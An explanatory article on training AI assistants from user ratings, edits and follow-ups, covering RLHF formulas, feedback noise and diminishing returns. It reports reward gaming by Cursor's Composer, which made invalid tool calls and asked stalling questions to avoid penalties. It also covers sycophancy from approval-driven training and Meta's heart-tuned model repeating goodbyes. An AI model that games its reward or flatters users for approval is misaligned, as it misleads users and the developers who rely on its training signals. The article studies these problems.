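# Diminishing returns from training AI models on user interaction data

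## How user interactions become training data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations. Developers build the model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives it general knowledge of language and the world. Supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers, makes it reply to requests. A further stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it on judgements of which of two replies is better or whether a reply deserved a thumbs-up.

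Interaction data are records of what users do with a deployed model, including ratings, choices between answers, edits, follow-up messages and return visits. A rating is explicit feedback because the user gives it as a deliberate judgement, while a rephrased question is implicit feedback because the developer has to infer from it that the first answer fell short. These data are plentiful, and they come from the people the product is for. But each further batch tends to improve the model less than the one before, and a model trained heavily on user approval can get worse while its ratings go up. The best-known example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction.

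### Who gives the feedback

Early work relied on paid workers to judge model outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, but OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

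Volunteers are another source. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public comparison site, visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. Unlike most people using an assistant, these visitors come to compare models.

Users want an answer, and any judgement they give of it is a by-product. They may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or the product may show them two drafts and ask which they prefer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes a pair of drafts from ChatGPT so similar in content that a choice between them would be mostly noise. Such data may still be worth using because paid experts working from written guidelines may not want what users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for Meta's assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, but concede that user signals are sparse, usually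 yes-or-no, and sometimes adversarial. Professional workforces still produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert, so user feedback mostly supplements paid judgements.

Large developers do reserve the right to train on what users type and click. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The current policies differ in detail:

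- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on content from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation may still go into training.
- Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows it for consumer chats where the user has agreed. Anthropic stores the conversation behind a thumbs rating for up to five years and may train on it.
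- Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying help pages allow it while a setting called Keep Activity is on. With the setting off, a user who submits feedback also hands over up to 24 hours of recent chats.
- GitHub has, since 24 April 2026, trained on data from individual users of its coding assistant Copilot unless they opt out. The data include thumbs ratings and the suggestions a programmer accepted or modified.

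OpenAI and GitHub exclude business customers' data from training by default. When other ChatGPT users opt out, OpenAI can still train on their new conversations, but only the ones they rate. Policies like these mainly establish what data a developer may use. Readers have to consult the technical papers to learn how many ratings a developer uses and how much weight it gives them.

### One rated answer, step by step

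Han and colleagues give an unusually full account of how user interactions become training data. A user who likes a reply from the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on it and pick the heart emoji, but only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Each log entry contains up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label, which is 1 if the reply received a heart and 0 if it didn't. The 0 label is crude because it covers both the replies people disliked and the far larger number that nobody reacted to.

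Developers then filter the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the heavy filtering Meta uses for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline removes private and unsafe material, prunes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the conversations. OpenAI's filter for InstructGPT also removed near-duplicates and personal details, and it took at most 200 prompts per user. Han and colleagues filtered very little. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even proper ones, but trying to remove such examples brought only marginal gains, so the team used a separate safety score later to address the problem.

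The surviving records then become training examples. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes roughly 100 million messages. Nie and colleagues mainly used preference comparisons, each showing which of two answers to the same prompt was preferred. A paid annotator reads a conversation from the product and ranks alternative replies to its last message by how engaging they are.

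The developer uses the examples to train a reward model, which scores answers as users or raters would. Han and colleagues built one from a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, the estimated chance that a user would give the reply a heart. The model can score replies that no user has seen. Its score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, how good the answer was for the person who asked, which nobody observes directly.

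The last stage updates the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. The policy writes four replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring reply more likely. Drawing N replies and keeping the highest-scoring one is called best-of-N. After about 10,000 such steps, each on a batch of 128, the birthday message has had a tiny effect on the replies the model gives everyone else. Meta then tested the new model against the old one on live users.

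### The two formulas

When the data are comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that answer A beats answer B on prompt *x* is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. (For hearts and thumbs the same logistic curve applies to the score of a single answer.)

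A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two answers is preferred from the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change its predictions, so comparisons can teach the model that A is better than B without teaching it whether A is good. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong.

The second formula describes what the policy update tries to achieve:

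$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, *y* an answer it writes, and π<sub>ref</sub> the model before this stage of training. The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over answers written by π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under π and its probability under π<sub>ref</sub>. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Some papers instead limit the divergence to a fixed amount, K, which has much the same effect.

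The penalty for moving away from the original model dates back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). A reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a main reason for keeping the policy close to the original. It also gives the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148. Small mistakes in the reward can therefore cause large changes in behaviour, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also points out.

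Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. The method rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training then uses the comparisons between answers directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the starting model.

### What "more user feedback" can mean

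The phrase covers three different changes, and arguments about user feedback often slide between them.

A developer can collect more comparisons. Increasing their number, M, from 100,000 to a million should make the reward model more accurate without necessarily changing anything else.

A developer can also give the user signal more weight. Real products combine several rewards, and Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how much the heart score counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness scores, from a reward model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4% and 16%. The heart data were the same in every run, so the drop in helpfulness came from the weighting rather than from more user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we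 missed with sycophancy* (2025) likewise describes thumbs ratings as one added reward among several in the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew.

A developer can also optimise harder against the existing signal by training for more steps, using a larger N in best-of-N, or lowering β. These changes increase optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or selection pushes towards answers with a high proxy reward. In practice, optimisation pressure is hard to separate from weighting, because a heavier weight on hearts also pushes the policy further towards answers the heart model scores highly.

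### Gains that shrink and gains that reverse

"Diminishing returns" can describe two patterns. Returns can be sublinear, meaning each addition of data improves the model less than the last but still improves it. Or the model can improve up to a peak, after which returns are negative and each addition makes it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain from preference data grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the divergence budget is not the limiting factor. In arbitrary units, 1,000 comparisons give a gain of 2.63, 10,000 give 3.03, 100,000 give 3.39 and a million give 3.72. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.41 and takes 9,000 more comparisons. Going from 100,000 to a million adds 0.32 and takes 900,000 more, so each of those comparisons adds less than a hundredth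 as much. Collecting them may be a poor use of money, but it does not harm the model.

In an invented example, the data stays fixed while the policy moves further from its starting point. At distances of K = 1, 4, 9 and 16, the proxy reward has risen by 2, 4, 6 and 8, while the true reward has risen by 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0. The best place to stop is K = 4, where the true reward is highest. Over-optimisation is the range beyond that point, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. By K = 16 the true reward has lost all its improvement, but a developer who tracks only the proxy reward sees steady progress.

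Real training runs have produced both plateaus and declines. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but results on most reasoning tests, including mathematics and coding, improved quickly and then almost stopped improving. Nie and colleagues report a decline. They compared the twelfth version of their character model with its predecessor on conversations from real users, and the reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, against 50% to 65% for versions that had done well. After version 12 was released to users, the breadth of engagement barely changed (+0.05%), and its depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%.

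## What ratings, edits and replies from users can teach a model

A developer can usually learn very little from a single user record. Most answers get no rating, and a rating may depend as much on the user's habits or the screen layout as on the answer. But some signals are much more informative than others, and a developer whose product has enough traffic can learn even from weak ones.

### Thumbs, hearts and accepted code

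Users rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, in which 372 users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They also seldom expressed strong feelings in writing, with about 0.2% of turns extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. Users of Meta's assistant put hearts on about 0.1% of messages.

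When a label is rarely positive, each message can teach a model little. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. A label that is positive once in a thousand messages carries at most 0.011 bits per message, while one that is positive 30% of the time can carry 0.88 bits, nearly 80 times as much. Whether a programmer accepts a code completion is a label in that range. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the completions they see in JetBrains editors, and gives 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022.

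The ceiling is reached only if the label depends solely on the quality of the answer, and hearts depend heavily on other things. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often leave one as a sign-off. A message containing the word "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Hearts do correlate with retention, which Meta cares about. When the share of a new user's messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like the product may both give hearts and stay, so this correlation doesn't show that hearts measure the quality of answers. The reward model trained on hearts was also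 poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

It matters less that users give hearts and thumbs to one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Han and colleagues took a public set of preference comparisons, removed one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the remaining labelled answers. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than a model trained on the full pairs.

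Whether a developer accepts a code suggestion depends on more than the quality of the code. Developers often accept a suggestion and put off checking it, as *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes, so an acceptance can mean only that the code looked promising. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came from developers with a markedly higher past acceptance rate, so the label partly reflects the developer. It also partly reflects how the editor presents suggestions. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when ignored suggestions stopped reappearing, even though the model was the same. Anyone comparing only the dismissals before and after that change would have thought the model had improved.

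Whether a user keeps suggested code is a better test of its quality than whether they accepted it. Copilot's team counts how many accepted characters the user has not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes, which catches an immediate change of mind but not a bug that turns up the next day. The team uses these counts to compare models in live tests. In training, it used a language model's grade for each suggestion as the reward, even though Copilot has plenty of acceptance data.

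Edits give a model more information than acceptances because they include the user's correction. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes how a developer can use the edited text as an example answer for supervised fine-tuning, or record a preference for the edited version over the original. Its experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how well these methods work with real ones. Unedited drafts are hard to interpret because the user may have been happy with the text or may have abandoned it.

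### What people write next

Follow-up messages are the most plentiful signal in ordinary chat. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In another 26.5%, the user tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. A further 4.8% just repeated the prompt, and 1.25% were praise.

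Session length is a poor measure of quality. In the same data, the user was trying again and giving feedback in 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. A conversation may run long because the user enjoys it or because the assistant keeps getting things wrong, and a developer who rewards length rewards both. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model, because they may have little to do with any particular response.

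Finding the feedback in a conversation is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand and then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. With their best prompt, the model found 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged actually contained any. *WildReward* (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-ups by tone and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, so a user moving on without comment is weak evidence that the answer was good.

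Some genuine feedback would still teach a model the wrong thing. *WildReward* found users complaining about correct refusals. In conversations from Arena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that drew praise were attempts to jailbreak the model, or talk it out of its safety rules. The users were encouraging it to go on. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore also reward answers to jailbreak attempts.

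A complaint can also be right for one user but not for others. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model decide which complaints should change the answer for all future users with the same question, and it picked 47.9% of them. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86%. So about half of real complaints could help personalise a model but should not change how it answers everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that one message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or for no lasting change.

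### Skewed samples and random errors

Users who respond are not a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed products, with response rates that differ by a factor of 10 to 30 between groups of conversations. Its simulations assume that dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If 80% of users are satisfied but the remaining 20% are ten times as likely to leave a rating, only 29% of ratings will be positive. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 80%.

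Random errors are more forgiving, because extra data does cancel them. It just takes a lot of it. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and misclicks or careless choices flip a fraction *e* of the comparisons at random. The share of records that favour A is then

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With *e* = 0.3, a true preference of 60% shows up in the records as 54%. The lead over an even split has shrunk from ten points to four, which is a factor of 1 − 2*e*. To recover *p*, the developer subtracts *e* from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2*e*, and the division magnifies the sampling error as well. Since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, getting back to the original precision takes about

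$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many comparisons. For *e* = 0.3 that is 1/0.16, or about six times. At an error rate of 0.1 the factor is 1.6, at 0.2 it is 2.8, and at 0.4 it is 25. At 0.5 the records are coin tosses and no amount of them will do.

Estimating a 60% preference with a standard error of two percentage points takes 600 clean comparisons, or about 3,900 if 30% of the records are flipped. A product that gets one usable judgement per thousand messages would then need 3.9 million messages instead of 600,000. The simple formula assumes that preferences are fairly evenly split. When 90% of people prefer A, flipping 30% of the records raises the requirement about sixteenfold, because so few clean comparisons would have been enough.

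Developers seldom know *e*, so they usually cannot make the correction. Without it, the answers keep their ranking but the gaps between their rewards shrink. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead in reward looks like 0.37 points when 30% of the choices are flipped. If the errors lean one way, for instance because users favour the more flattering answer, the correction does not work and the ranking may also be wrong.

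### Training on logged conversations

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints in chat logs make good training data. They took WildChat prompts whose answers had drawn a complaint and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, to write new answers. They gave it only the prompt in one version and added the user's complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per version. For comparison, they trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts and tried KTO, a method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each logged answer. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

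| Training data (WildChat) | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers labelled good or bad (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

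Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but poor ones on the hard WildBench requests, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from copying a stronger model, which needs no user feedback. On the short questions, using complaints from Arena conversations instead of WildChat ones still helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

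Don-Yehiya and colleagues object that the automated judges in such studies cannot recognise a good correction. They asked two models to revise 1,000 real answers that had drawn complaints, both with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge chose that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen, apparently because changes of style influenced its choice.

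If judges are that unreliable, Liu and colleagues may well have undervalued the complaints. But the objection also has weaknesses. On real conversations, human annotators barely agreed with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on answers in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted the errors, and complaints raised the rate of successful fixes there too. The larger gap is that these experiments didn't train any models. A model that can fix an answer after someone points out the mistake won't necessarily do better on the next user's question, and developers collecting training data need to know whether it will.

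Jin and colleagues trained a model on users' replies. In their method, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, and is then trained by direct preference optimisation to prefer the rewrite to the original. They included the most important control, which follows the same procedure but rewrites without access to the original answer or the message. On conversations from users held out of training, a language model judged Llama's answers before this training better than ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. The control raised this to 46.3% and the full method to 52.0%.

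So around 70% of the improvement came without user feedback. The feedback added about six points on conversations like those in the logs, but much less on two standard sets of test prompts. The full method scored 35.2 to the control's 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 51.2 to 50.0 on Arena-Hard. The feedback helped most with personal preferences. When the models also received a summary of the user's past conversations, the full method scored 62.5% on matching that user's preferences, compared with 54.6% for the control.

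Without filters to remove poor prompts and rewrites, training on user replies gained only 2.5 points on the held-out users' conversations, so most of the benefit depended on filtering. A dataset drawn from 1,268 people also beat one of the same size drawn from ten, so a conversation from a new user seems to add more than another from a regular one. Breadth is one of the attractions of this kind of data. On a measure of how far apart requests are in meaning, WildChat scored 0.865, while two widely used sets of paid annotations scored 0.751 and 0.848.

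Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get rid of the rewriting step. Their method works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. It asks how probable each token *y<sub>i</sub>* of the original answer was given the conversation *x*, and how probable the same model finds it after also seeing the user's follow-up *o*:

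$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability when the objection is included in its context, so they get negative scores. When the follow-up is an unrelated request, the scores are close to zero and training hardly changes the model. This partly solves the problem of the many new requests that look like neutral feedback.

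Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0 (37.9 to 46.1) but dropped on the hard prompts (9.0 to 7.8). When they instead trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations picked at random, its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on the hard prompts was 13.4, slightly below the 14.0 it scored before training.

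In the same study, training Qwen3-4B directly on the assistant's side of the logs cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the logged answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. The useful part of an old log is what the user said about the answer. *DRIFT* (2025) uses this feedback to build comparisons in which an answer the user disliked is rejected and a new answer from the current model is preferred. It beat SPIN and IterDPO, two methods that rely more on a model's own outputs, on WildBench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

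There is little evidence from real users on hard reasoning. Jin and colleagues raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but they used simulated users. No public dataset recorded people discussing complex reasoning with a model, so the researchers took maths solutions in which human annotators had already located the faulty step and wrote user messages pointing to it. The result shows that accurate error reports help, but real users of a maths assistant would have to find the errors themselves.

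### Training on live users

Companies that run the product can test a retrained model on the people who supplied the data. The heavier weights on hearts that made Meta's assistant somewhat less helpful also changed its replies in ways that recognisably reflected the heart data. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher. Both retrained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

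Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people had already been giving them. The rate of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.8% at the lower weight and 12.7% at the higher. The reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts strongly predicted the change in hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the reward model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

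Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a signal closer to the user's actual goal. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, so it can afford noise that would sink a smaller product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple case. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

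$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by speaking up only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the length of a suggestion and other details. The company puts a new version in front of users, collects their responses and updates the model again, with each round taking one and a half to two hours. This matters because the method needs data from the model it is updating, and data from the previous version goes stale.

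The resulting model, which became Cursor's default in 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The model mainly learned from users when not to make a suggestion. This is an improvement for people trying to concentrate, and it would be hard to teach with a curated set of coding problems.

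In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. They call the objective noisy and say progress takes large batches. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

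Composer also exploited flaws in how Cursor converted behaviour into rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. In both cases, the model gained some control over which of its actions users judged. Cursor now counts invalid tool calls as failures and has changed the reward for edits.

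### Answers that users cannot judge

A programmer finds out fairly soon whether code runs, but someone who asks about tax law may never learn that the answer was wrong, so the logs can contain thanks for a wrong answer. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) isolates this problem with simulated users and very small models. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a separate model judged successful after reading only the user's request and reaction.

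The first tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop, where the user could see whether the right product had arrived. One version of the reaction-reader scored polite goodbyes as approval. It gave its top score to a shopper's message that said "thank you so much for trying to help me!", though the model had bought nothing. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three such messages. Kongsilp then built a stricter reaction-reader that counted only clear verdicts on the result. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on the true outcomes.

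The stricter reader also missed more of the real approvals. Those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although their training examples were still clean. Kongsilp attributes this to having too few examples. The shop is also a narrow test, since nearly all the model learned there was to complete a purchase at all.

In the last experiment, the model handled customer-service requests, and the simulated customers could not see whether it had changed their booking or order. The strict reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for. A better reader would not have helped, because the customers did not know whether their requests had been carried out.

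## How gains shrink as preference data grows

Gains from preference data shrink quickly as the data grows. Aouad and colleagues give the most precise result. They prove that in a simplified model of training the gain can grow no faster than a square-root-of-the-logarithm curve, and their experiments come close to that curve. Other teams have added millions of comparisons or prompts and reported anything from steady improvement to a loss. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the extra data contained and which tests the teams used.

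### A ceiling on the gain

The proof starts from a large pool of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a prompt arrives, each answer in the pool has a probability *p* of being relevant to it. The developer already has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come. The starting policy picks a relevant answer blindly, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed K. Its gain, Δ, is the average true reward of the answers it picks, minus μ. The theorem is

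$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Whichever is smaller, the divergence budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the ceiling.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt (*p* = 0.001) and the developer has a million comparisons (*M* = 1,000,000). Then log(1 + 2*pM*) is 7.6. If the budget K is only 4, the gain cannot exceed 2.83σ, and about 27,000 comparisons would give the same ceiling. Raising K to 7.6 lifts the ceiling to 3.9σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K in step with log(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

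The limit from K reflects how little a policy can change if it has to stay near its starting point. The starting policy ignores rewards, so it hits on an exceptionally good answer only as often as the bell curve allows, and a policy close to it cannot do so much more often. A standard inequality from information theory turns this into a bound that holds for every positive number *t*:

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

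The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so each has an expected reward of μ. On average, at most 2*pM* of the judged answers are relevant to the prompt. Even if all their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of *m* draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average answer. When *m* is large, the best draw improves very slowly as *m* grows. On average, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9.

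Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes close to this ceiling. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. For 1,000 answers, this takes 499,500 comparisons. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer it can within its budget. Because the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number, the method comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. The method also works when the judgements are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that case it ranks answers by their share of wins, and the errors average out with enough comparisons.

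The theorem's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent, which implies that comparing two answers gives no information about a third that nobody has judged. But developers build reward models to score such answers, and a reward model that has learned to detect a wrong sum can detect it in a new answer too. The only allowance for this is *p*, a crude measure of how useful a judgement made for one prompt is for another. The theorem gives good reason to expect a particular curve, but only an experiment can show whether real reward models follow it.

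### Testing the curve

For the test, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which Nvidia made from Llama 3.3, in place of human users and treated its scores as the true reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena and had a small language model write 600 answers to each. They split these into 300 pairs per prompt and labelled each pair with the 70B model's preference. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

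Each proxy then picked the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For every value of M, the researchers recorded the highest average true reward the proxy reached at any N. They fitted four curves to the results from ten versions of the 0.6B proxy, each trained on a different amount of data. The R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit, were 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

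The result clearly rules out a gain proportional to the amount of data, or even to its square root. For the smallest proxy, it does not distinguish √(log M) from log M. The two are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. When the researchers added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted the 0.6B proxy very slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With clean labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better by a small but statistically significant margin. On either curve, each extra comparison adds less than the one before. Each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount under log M, but a shrinking amount under √(log M).

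If the gain is proportional to √(log M), the numbers look like this:

| Comparisons (M) | √(log M) | Added by the last tenfold increase | Data needed for another 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.41 | 7 times as much |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 0.36 | 11 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.32 | 18 times as much |
| 10,000,000 | 4.01 | 0.30 | 30 times as much |

The last column follows from the formula, because raising √(log M) by 10% means raising log M by 21%, which turns M into M<sup>1.21</sup>. If a product gets one usable comparison per thousand messages, going from one million comparisons to ten million would take nine billion more messages and raise its gain by 8%.

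Random noise also does less harm when the curve is flat, so a large product can tolerate careless clicks. If 30% of choices are flipped at random, a million comparisons carry about as much information as 160,000 clean ones. On this curve, that lowers the gain by about 7%, from 3.72 to 3.46.

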